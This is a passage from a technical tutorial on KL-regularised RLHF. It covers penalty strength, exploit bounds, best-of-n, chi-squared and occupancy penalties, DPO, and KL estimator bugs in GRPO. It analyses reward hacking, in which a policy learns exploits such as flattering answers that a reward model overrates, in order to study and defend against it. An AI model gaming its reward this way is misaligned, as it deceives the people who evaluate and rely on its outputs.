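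Odds make the correspondence easier to see. The reference policy's odds of the exploit against the ordinary response are 1 to 900. At β = 1, the reward model supplies evidence of 403 to 1 in favour of the exploit. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.45 to 1, which matches the 0.198 and 0.442 in the table. Halving β squares the evidence, which has the same effect as adding a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength. At β = 0.5, the evidence for the exploit is about 163,000 to 1, which outweighs its prior probability of one in a thousand.

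On this reading, β represents how much to trust the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update under a strong penalty as modest. As β approaches zero, the policy is updated as if the scores were certain. This would be reasonable if the reward model never made mistakes, but the second witness in the example only repeats the first.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to argue that the penalty matters even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response, so a model asked for a short story would write the same story every time. They cite earlier work that found less fluent or less varied output after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. With the penalty, the target is a distribution in which other responses keep some probability.

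The Bayesian reading also distinguishes between training toward a bad target distribution and failing to reach the target. The exploit in the example comes from the target distribution, so a better optimizer would produce it more reliably. Developers can also try to reach the target without changing the model's weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, applies the same equivalence to agents whose weights developers can't access.

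Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β. They also say that it does not yet explain an observation from Anthropic's RLHF experiments, in which the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exact solution does give that relation in a simple case. If the scores of reference responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best policy gains σ²/β in expected proxy reward at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so

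gain = σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, the first nat can raise the expected proxy reward by 1.4, and doubling that gain takes a total of 4 nats. These figures describe the best policies at different values of β, not the successive steps of one run, so they are at most part of the explanation. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows more generally that the possible gain depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme scores, and that the square-root limit no longer holds when errors are heavy-tailed.

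### How common an exploit can become

The example assumed a particular reward for the exploit. A KL budget also limits how common an exploit can become whatever its reward. The derivation sorts all responses into two groups, exploits and everything else. Let q be the total probability of exploits under the reference policy and p their total probability under the trained policy. As *ThinkSafe* (2026) shows, the KL divergence splits exactly into the divergence between the two groups' totals and the divergence within each group. The divergence within a group can't be negative, so

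p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ] ≤ KL(π ‖ ρ).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that throwing away detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. For a given q, the left side grows as p rises above q, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) notes, so each KL budget has a largest possible p:

| KL budget (nats) | Exploit starts at 1 in 10 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a million |
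|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 69% | 22% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 53% | 26% |
| 6 | 100% | 91% | 48% |
| Needed to make it certain | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

A KL budget gives less protection against rare exploits than one might expect. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer only reduces its ceiling at 1 nat from 22 percent to 9.5. The reason is that the cost of making a response common grows with the logarithm of its rarity. A slightly looser version of the bound shows this directly:

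p ≤ (KL + 0.69) / log(1/q).

The ceiling is the worst case, in which all of the policy's KL divergence from the reference comes from making exploits more likely. At β = 1 in the three-response example, the divergence is 1.20 nats, which would allow an exploit share of 26 percent. The actual share is 20 percent because some of the divergence comes from the good response becoming more likely.

Applying the bound requires a rough estimate of q. A thousand samples from the reference have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one 1-in-1,000 exploit, though someone still has to recognise it. They will almost certainly not contain a 1-in-a-million exploit. Developers also usually measure the KL divergence as an average over prompts. A policy can average 1 nat while exploiting the reward model every time on 7 percent of prompts, at 13.8 nats each, and behaving exactly like the reference on the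 rest.

The bound also applies only to the prompts used in training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a case where those prompts included a safety instruction. The small KL values from training therefore did not limit how much the rate of unsafe answers could change in plain chat without that instruction.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling also moves the output away from the reference, although it changes no weights. Its KL divergence is approximately

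log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation uses a response's rank u, the share of reference responses that score lower. For a random draw from the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest u among n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by that factor. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even a large search moves the policy only a modest distance from the reference.

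Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also proved that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers, where even the most likely response has a tiny probability, but not for one-word answers.

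Best-of-n can over-optimize too. In the three-response example, it returns the exploit whenever any of the n draws is the exploit. The expected true reward is 1.55 at n = 16, peaks at 1.78 around n = 36, and falls to −1.16 at n = 1,000. The peak is four times the best result for the KL penalty in the table. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would behave the same whether the exploit scored 6 or 2.1. But under the KL penalty at β = 1, the exploit's 4-point lead over the good response multiplies the exploit's odds relative to the good response by 55. For a given KL divergence, no policy has a higher expected proxy reward than π*, but in this example much of the extra proxy reward comes from the exploit. The KL penalty would do much better if the error in the exploit's score were smaller.

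### Distance without direction

Dividing π* for one response by π* for another cancels Z and leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ ρ(a) / ρ(b) ] · exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β ).

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the policy as under the reference at every β.

Suppose the "good" response in the example is really two responses, each with a proxy reward of 2. One is sound and has a reference probability of 0.066. The other sounds equally expert but contains a serious mistake, and has a reference probability of 0.033. Training at β = 1 raises these probabilities by the same factor, to 0.24 and 0.12. No value of β can favour the sound response over the mistaken one, because the penalty only limits how far the policy moves and the reward alone determines the direction.

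Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for verifiers that accept some wrong answers. Two situations can have identical training records, in which the verifier accepts answers A and B, even though only A is correct in the first and only B in the second. An update that makes B rarer helps in the first situation and does damage in the second. A KL penalty uses only the policy's and the reference's probabilities, which are the same in both situations, so it can't guarantee fewer accepted mistakes without also risking correct answers. Such a guarantee requires extra information about correctness, such as people checking a sample of accepted answers.

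A small KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that a policy is safe. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a policy can move far from the reference in directions where the scores are accurate, or concentrate on an exploit near the reference. If the reference produces an exploit 10 percent of the time, the trained policy can produce it 69 percent of the time with a KL divergence of only one nat.

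The same ratio explains why a run with a KL penalty can still lose variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasise that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies a response's relative odds by 22,000. If a rare answer and a common one are equally good, lowering β won't improve the rare one's relative odds. The paper proposes giving good but rare answers extra reward to make up for their low reference probability.

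Actual training can depart from these ratios because one network handles every prompt. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. At the exact optimum, the wrong answer's average share of accepted answers would have stayed at its starting value of about 13 percent. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced that share to 2.5 percent, because training on the other 63 problems penalised the same answer. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16 percent, with large differences between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. The mechanism should also apply to useful language models, which are far larger, because their prompts share parameters too.

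Limits on what a network can represent cause further departures. Dymetman compares two policies on a toy problem with three correct answers. One is right 93 percent of the time and keeps the correct answers in almost the same proportions as the reference. The other is right 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. When β is small enough, the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective. If a network can't reach the ideal mixture, weakening the penalty can push it towards a few safe answers.

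### Fluent text and reliable scores

For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was meant to keep the text fluent and varied, and to keep responses where the reward model is reliable. These two purposes are easy to confuse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives similar reasons for the penalty.

The penalty is well suited to keeping text fluent because the reference policy is a good model of fluent text. If each token in a string of 20 random tokens has a probability of 1 in 50,000 under the reference, the whole string has a probability of about exp(−216). At β = 0.1, the string's reward would have to exceed that of ordinary responses by about 22 points for it to become common. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 3 points means that 95 percent of raters would prefer the higher-scoring response. Such a string could become common only if the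 reward model overrated it by a very large amount, which might still happen with strange text.

The penalty does much less to prevent a fluent exploit. If the reference policy gives a flattering answer 1 percent of the time, a reward advantage of about half a point is enough to make such answers common at the same β. A policy can therefore write fluently throughout a run while it learns to exploit the reward model, so fluent samples are weak evidence that the penalty is strong enough.

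Whether the penalty keeps the scores reliable depends on where the reward model's training data came from. A response's probability under the reference policy helps predict how reliable its score is only if the reward model learned from similar responses. If the comparisons came from other models, the scores may be unreliable even at a KL divergence of zero, as the experiment by Razin and colleagues showed.

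The two purposes can also call for different limits on how far the policy moves. When developers collect new comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model, its scores become more reliable on the kind of response that policy produces. The policy could then safely move further, but the penalty still depends on its full distance from the original reference.

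## Choosing the reference policy and the measure of distance

Most developers use the SFT model as the reference and KL(π ‖ ρ) as the measure of distance. These defaults are reasonable for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. They work less well when the SFT model rarely gives a good answer, when an exploit is rare but scores very highly, or when the policy is an agent that acts over many steps.

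### What a reference must offer

A reference policy should already give good responses some probability, because the KL penalty for making a rare response common applies to good responses as well as exploits. Training also can't reward a response that the model never samples. Developers can check a reference by drawing 20 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and having people look for good ones. If the reference gives a good response to a prompt 10 percent of the time, 20 draws have an 88 percent chance of including at least one.

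Exploits should be much rarer under the reference than good responses are. If an exploit leads a good response by Δ points of proxy reward, it becomes the more common of the two when β falls below

Δ / log [ ρ(good) / ρ(exploit) ].

In the three-response example, the threshold is 4 / log 99, or 0.87. If the exploit were a hundred times rarer, the threshold would be 0.43, so developers could halve β before the exploit took over. They have no such margin if the reference already flatters users or invents citations.

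The reward model should also be trained on responses like the reference policy's, so that it scores them reliably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a simple version of this. If the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20 percent of the variance of the true reward, its scores have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true reward on that behaviour.

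### The SFT model, the pretrained model or several models

The SFT model usually meets these conditions best, because it answers in the right format and developers often sample their comparisons from it. Its main weakness is that SFT on a small or uniform set of examples can narrow the range of answers, and the penalty then keeps the policy close to that narrow range.

The pretrained model, before SFT, produces a wider range of text, which may matter for fiction or brainstorming. Developers can start training from the SFT model and still measure the distance from the pretrained one. But a pretrained model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. If it answers only 1 percent of the time, any policy that always answers is at least 4.6 nats away from it. This doesn't change the relative odds of two answers, but it makes the KL divergence harder to interpret, since most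 of a 6-nat divergence could come from a change of format. The pretrained model has also learned to imitate spam and boilerplate, some of which the reward model may overrate.

Developers can also use several references at once. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, derive the exact solution for a penalty of β · Σ αᵢ KL(π ‖ ρᵢ), where the weights αᵢ add up to 1. The weighted average of log(π/ρᵢ) is log π minus the logarithm of the product of the ρᵢ, each raised to the power αᵢ. The whole penalty therefore equals, apart from a constant, the penalty for a single combined reference:

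ρ̂(y|x) = Π ρᵢ(y|x)^αᵢ / F, where F makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The best policy is then ρ̂ · exp(r/β) / Z, as before. The combined reference is a weighted geometric mean, so a response needs some probability under every model. Suppose one model gives an exploit 10 percent of the time and another gives it once in ten thousand. With equal weights, the combined reference gives it only 0.3 percent of the time, whereas a plain average would give it 5 percent of the time. The geometric mean also lowers the probability of a good answer that only one model is likely to give, so it suits models that share strengths but have different faults. For models with different strengths, the plain average is more suitable.

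The penalty for several references is easy to compute because it needs only each model's log-probability for the response, though every extra model adds computation. Fitting the reward model is harder, because the analysis assumes that the comparisons also come from the combined reference, which is hard to sample from exactly for the same reason as π*. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that the gain justifies the added difficulty. It cites a method that needs less computation, which averages the weights of two SFT models to make one reference.

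### Reverse and forward KL

Researchers call KL(π ‖ ρ) the reverse KL and KL(ρ ‖ π) the forward KL. Reverse KL is the standard because it is easy to estimate during training and most heavily penalises responses that the reference policy would rarely produce.

Forward KL averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, so it mainly penalises dropping them. Minimising it on its own amounts to SFT on responses sampled from the reference. With a reward added, the best policy is

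π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every response that the reference can give keeps some probability, and for this reason Aminian and colleagues associate forward KL with more varied output. With several references, the forward penalty leads to the plain average of their probabilities.

Forward KL protects against exploits much less than reverse KL does. A policy can output an exploit half the time and otherwise copy the reference, and its forward KL will be at most 0.69 nats, however rare the exploit was under the reference. Adding a forward KL penalty is sensible when a policy is losing variety, but it is a poor replacement for reverse KL when the reward model makes large errors.

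### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities, where KL averages its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = E[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] − 1,

with the average again over the policy's responses. Suppose training has made a response 200 times as likely as it was under the reference. Each time the policy gives it, the response contributes log 200, or 5.3, to the average for KL, and 199 to the average for chi-squared. If training doubles its probability again, the contribution to KL rises by only 0.7, while the contribution to chi-squared rises by 200.

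This matters most for rare exploits. For each measure, the table shows the largest share of responses that could be exploits under a budget of 1. The budgets are in different units, so the useful comparison is along each row.

| Budget | Exploit starts at 1 in 10 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 69% | 22% | 9.5% |
| Chi-squared of 1 | 40% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

If an already rare exploit is made a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the highest probability the trained policy can give it falls by a factor of about 32 with the chi-squared budget, but only 2.3 with the KL budget.

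Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a deeper reason to prefer chi-squared, which is that it limits how much worse a reward model's errors can become when the policy moves. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) × typical error under ρ,

where the typical error is the root mean square. At a chi-squared divergence of 3, the average error can be at most twice the typical error under the reference. A KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee. For a policy only 1 nat away that gives a one-in-a-million exploit as often as the table allows, √(1 + χ²) is about 95.

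The best policy under a chi-squared penalty also responds less sharply to high scores. Until some response's probability reaches zero, it is

π(y) = ρ(y) · [ 1 + ( r(y) − r̄ ) / (2β) ],

where r̄ is the reference's average proxy reward. Probabilities rise in a straight line with the reward, while under reverse KL they rise exponentially. In the three-response example, this makes a large difference. The table shows the best policy for each measure at roughly the β that gives the highest true reward:

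| Measure | β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 7 | 86% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL | 1.5 | 68% | 28% | 4.1% | 0.44 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0% | 97% | 3.0% | 1.85 |

The example favors the chi-squared penalty because the highest-scoring response is rare and bad. If that response were worth its score of 6, the same penalty would limit an excellent answer to a probability of 3 percent. Because a chi-squared penalty also makes rare good responses harder to learn, it makes the first criterion for a reference policy more important.

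The zero in the last row can be a problem because the policy never gives the ordinary response. Huang and colleagues add a KL term, which keeps every probability above zero. They prove that, with this mixed penalty, the number of comparisons needed to roughly match a target policy depends on that policy's own chi-squared divergence from the reference. For standard methods with a KL penalty, known guarantees depend on the largest divergence of any policy the network could represent, including bad ones. The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the reference and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Its bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so it is more useful for choosing a penalty than for estimating how many comparisons are needed.

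### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues also arrive at chi-squared, but they start from a definition of exploitation. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Exploitation occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes mediocre policies that still do at least as well as the reference, and rewards that were always the opposite of the goal.

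In the three-response example, the correlation under the reference is 0.89, yet a policy that maximises the proxy always gives the exploit. At β = 1 the policy counts as exploiting, because its true reward of 0.12 is below the reference's 0.20. At β = 1.5 it doesn't count as exploiting, although the exploit is 41 times as common as under the reference. The definition is therefore useful for deciding whether to keep the trained policy or go back to the reference, but it can miss an exploit when other improvements outweigh its harm.

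If κ is the correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/κ) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − κ²) · χ² ) ],

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. For instance, with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.4, the right side is slightly negative, so nothing guarantees an improvement. Less reliable proxies therefore need a stronger penalty. Developers don't know κ, but they can estimate it by having people rate a sample of the reference's behaviour.

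The χ² in this bound compares the two policies' occupancy measures, which cover both the situations each policy reaches and the actions it takes in them. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less than the reference at each step, and the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This change barely raises a penalty on actions but clearly raises a penalty on situations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty from a broad class based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

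The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers one prompt, because the prompts come from a fixed set and the policy can't affect which ones it sees. This doesn't hold for long conversations or agents that use tools, where the policy's early actions affect what it sees later.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure directly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a situation and action came from the policy being trained or from the reference policy. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of the pair's probabilities under the two policies, and they computed the penalty from that estimate.

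They tested the penalties on five tasks:

- In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, a car that the policy controlled stopped on a slip road so that traffic on the motorway could keep moving fast.
- In the pandemic task, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political cost.
- The glucose task was the insulin simulation.
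- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler, from where every tomato appeared watered.
- The last task was RLHF on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the reference policy imitated a competent controller or real policies, much as an SFT model imitates good answers. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

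| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
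| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. For glucose, penalising actions alone did not improve on the reference policy, while penalising both situations and actions came close to the −43.4 reached by training on the true reward. Changing from KL to chi-squared generally made less difference than including situations. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose each coefficient using the true reward, which developers can't do in practice.

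In the RLHF task, chi-squared's main advantage over KL was consistency across runs. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained policies' answers with the SFT model's. Across five runs with chi-squared, the trained policy won between 52.0 and 54.0 percent of comparisons. With KL, the median was 51.5 percent, but in one run the policy exploited the reward and won only 11.9 percent.

The best coefficients were 0.025 for KL and 0.0008 for chi-squared. At these values, making a response 10 times as likely reduces its reward by 0.058 points under KL and 0.007 under chi-squared. At 200 times as likely, the reductions are similar, at 0.13 and 0.16. At 2,000 times, they are 0.19 and 1.6. A well-tuned chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes small changes less than KL does, and only extreme changes much more.

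### Training for the worst plausible reward

A follow-up, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considers every true reward that would have the assumed correlation with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If g is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the quantity to maximise is

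κ · g − √(1 − κ²) · √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² limits the penalty to the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain doesn't account for. In the example above, with κ = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations.

Liu and colleagues also found that Laidlaw's team had trained the classifier too little, so the policy still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached. More training of the classifier reduced these visits in the traffic and tomato tasks.

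The new method did far better on worst-case reward in the traffic task, scoring −268 against −19,600 for Laidlaw's method. This is unsurprising, since worst-case reward is what the new method maximises. On true reward, it did better in the pandemic task and slightly better for glucose, but worse for traffic, tomatoes and RLHF. In RLHF, it kept about two thirds of the improvement over the reference that Laidlaw's method achieved. That loss may be acceptable where a bad failure would be very harmful, but it is large for an ordinary chatbot. The method also needs a value for κ, and Liu and colleagues suggest starting around 0.3 to 0.4 if it is unknown.

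### The reference in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, needs no separate reward model but still needs a reference. It uses the exact solution in reverse. If π is the best policy for some reward, that reward must equal β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ] plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels the constant, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. The loss depends on how much more the policy has raised the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one's. The policy can still move far from the reference. At β = 0.1, fitting a 75 percent preference between two responses means multiplying their relative odds by about 60,000. Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of each ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. To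 fit the same preference, the chosen response then has to become only about 10 times as likely if the rejected one keeps its reference probability.

### A short decision guide

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A chatbot whose SFT model often gives good answers | SFT model as reference, reverse KL |
| The SFT model almost never gives a good answer | Improve the SFT data before starting reinforcement learning |
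| The comparisons came from other models | Collect new ones from the reference before training |
| Several usable models with different faults | Reverse KL from all of them, if the extra computation is affordable |
| The policy is losing variety | Try adding a forward KL term while keeping reverse KL |
| Some runs find rare, high-scoring exploits | Add a chi-squared term and tune its coefficient separately |
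| An agent whose actions change what it sees next | Penalise the situations it reaches as well as its actions |
| A bad failure would cost far more than a missed improvement | Consider worst-case training |

For a first run, the simplest choice is the SFT model as the reference and reverse KL as the measure of distance. Developers can replace the reference partway through training, but the new one has to meet the same criteria.

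## Computing the penalty and setting its strength

Summing the KL divergence over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates it from responses the current policy generates. The estimate takes a few lines of code, but an easy mistake there can weaken, cancel or even reverse the penalty. The right penalty coefficient β depends on the scale of the reward and on how the code applies the penalty, so a value that worked in one project may be useless in another.

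### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

Lambert's *Regularization* gives code for calculating the penalty. After the policy generates a response, the policy and the reference policy each process the text once and assign a probability to every token. The code subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's at each token and adds up the differences. This adds one pass through the reference policy and requires the memory to hold it.

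Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.3. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.41, so the estimate from this response is 0.29 nats. A different response could easily give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes this estimate as correct on average but very noisy.

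Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed less noisy alternatives. Let w be the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The three estimators in common use are

k1 = −log w,

k2 = (log w)² / 2,

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

For the first token above, w is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which gives k1 = 0.69, k2 = 0.24 and k3 = 0.19. The three numbers differ because each is one sample's contribution to an average. To see the averages, suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives A 0.25 and B 0.75. The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats.

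| Estimator | Value if the policy gives A | Value if it gives B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.144 |

k1 has the right average, but its individual values are several times larger than that average and differ in sign. k2 varies much less and comes out slightly too high here. k3 varies little and also has the right average. It is k1 plus the extra term w − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's samples and mostly cancels the swings in k1.

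The averages are correct only if the tokens were sampled from the policy whose divergence is being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 computed on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. If the tokens in the example came from an old copy of the policy that still matched the reference, k3 would average 0.119, whereas KL(π ‖ ρ) is 0.144 and KL(ρ ‖ π) is 0.131. A KL curve computed from old samples can therefore look normal even when its values are wrong.

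These estimates are worth monitoring even in runs without a penalty. Lambert notes that a very large KL divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

### Why a correct average can give a wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, the rate at which the penalty changes with the policy's parameters. In the two-token example, the only free parameter is the probability of A. Raising it increases the true KL divergence at a rate of log(0.5/0.25) − log(0.5/0.75) = 1.10 nats per unit of probability.

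When the policy changes, an average over its own samples changes for two reasons. Each sample gives a different estimate, because its probability has changed, and the policy also draws each sample more or less often. Code can put the penalty in two places, and each place captures only one of these effects:

- In the loss, which is the quantity training minimises, the software differentiates the estimate at each sampled token. It ignores the change in how often the policy draws that token.
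- In the reward, the code subtracts the estimate as if it were a fixed score. Training then makes heavily penalised tokens rarer, but ignores the change in the estimate itself.

The results for the example, where the correct gradient is 1.10, are:

| Estimator | Gradient from the reward | Gradient from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| k3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward and no penalty at all in the loss, where its effects on A and B cancel on average. k2 is the reverse case of an estimator with a wrong average and, in the loss, a correct gradient for a single token. Putting k3 in both places gives 0.10 + 1.00, which is correct.

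k3 in the loss looks almost right in this example, but it is pushing toward a different target. Its gradient is that of the forward KL divergence at each token, and the gap widens when the reference makes a token rare. Suppose the policy gives A half the time and the reference gives it once in a million. The correct gradient is 13.8, while k3 in the loss gives 2.0. If the reference gave A once in a thousand, the correct gradient would be 6.9 and k3 in the loss would still give 2.0. The penalty then pushes no harder against a very rare token than against a fairly rare one, which is the weakness that makes forward KL a poor defence against exploits.

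k3 in the reward can push the wrong way. Suppose the reference gives A half the time but the policy's probability for it has dropped to 1 percent. The log-ratio for A is −3.9, so k1 in the reward gives the policy a bonus of 3.9β whenever it produces A, which helps to restore it. k3 can't be negative, and here it is 45. The policy loses 45β whenever it produces A, so it produces A even less and moves further from the reference.

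### What the estimators do in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a verifier as the reward. At each step, they sampled five responses per problem from the current policy, each at most 1,024 tokens long. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

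| Configuration | Outcome |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β, otherwise about the same as no penalty |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |
| k3 in the loss | Stable, with lower scores than k1 in the reward |

The outcomes fit the gradients well. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero but still adds noise, which Shah and colleagues suggest causes the instability. They attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to its large bias and variance, and the reversed push described above is probably part of that.

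k3 in the loss deserves the most attention because it is the standard choice in GRPO, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat it for Qwen by an average of 6 percent in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. The direction was consistent, but the size of the gain clearly depends on the model. Shah and colleagues also measured the forward KL divergence and the variety of the output during training, and neither explained why k1 did better.

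Raising β lowered the scores of both stable configurations. In a separate test on predicting what code does, training without a penalty worked best, as expected when a verifier supplies the reward. The experiments show which implementations work, but they can't measure how much a penalty protects against a flawed reward model.

Samples are often somewhat out of date in large training runs, because some computers generate responses while others update the policy. Shah and colleagues imitated this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with samples from several updates earlier. With such samples, none of the four configurations has an exactly correct gradient. Training became unstable without a penalty. At β = 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept it stable, a benefit unrelated to reward errors.

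Developers can check their configuration file to see which estimator they use and where they apply it. The widely used training libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL all have settings for applying k1 in the reward.

### Long responses and GRPO

Each token affects the tokens after it, and therefore their log-ratios. When k1 is in the reward, the penalty on a token is β times the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. When the penalty is in the loss, it usually includes only the token's own log-ratio. For a response of 500 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01, the penalty on the first token is 5β in the first case but only about 0.01β in the second. The same β can therefore give a strong penalty in one program and a negligible one in another.

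In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) prefer to penalise each token only for its own divergence when training models to reason. They argue that also penalising it for the divergence of later tokens doesn't help when chains of reasoning are long and rewards are reliable. This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose best configuration did include later divergence, but the responses in that study's main experiments were short, and Zhang and Ba made other changes too. They calculate the divergence exactly for the most likely next tokens, estimate the rest from a sample, and replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy. Together, these changes raised a small model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. Their argument also depends on reliable rewards, which a reward model doesn't provide.

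GRPO creates a further problem for a penalty in the reward. It subtracts the average reward for the prompt from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a prompt has two responses that both score 8, with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.03. The penalized rewards are 7.99 and 7.97, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1. The responses were equally good, but the policy gets a full-strength signal based only on the penalty. Lowering β, even by a factor of a hundred, would not weaken that signal.

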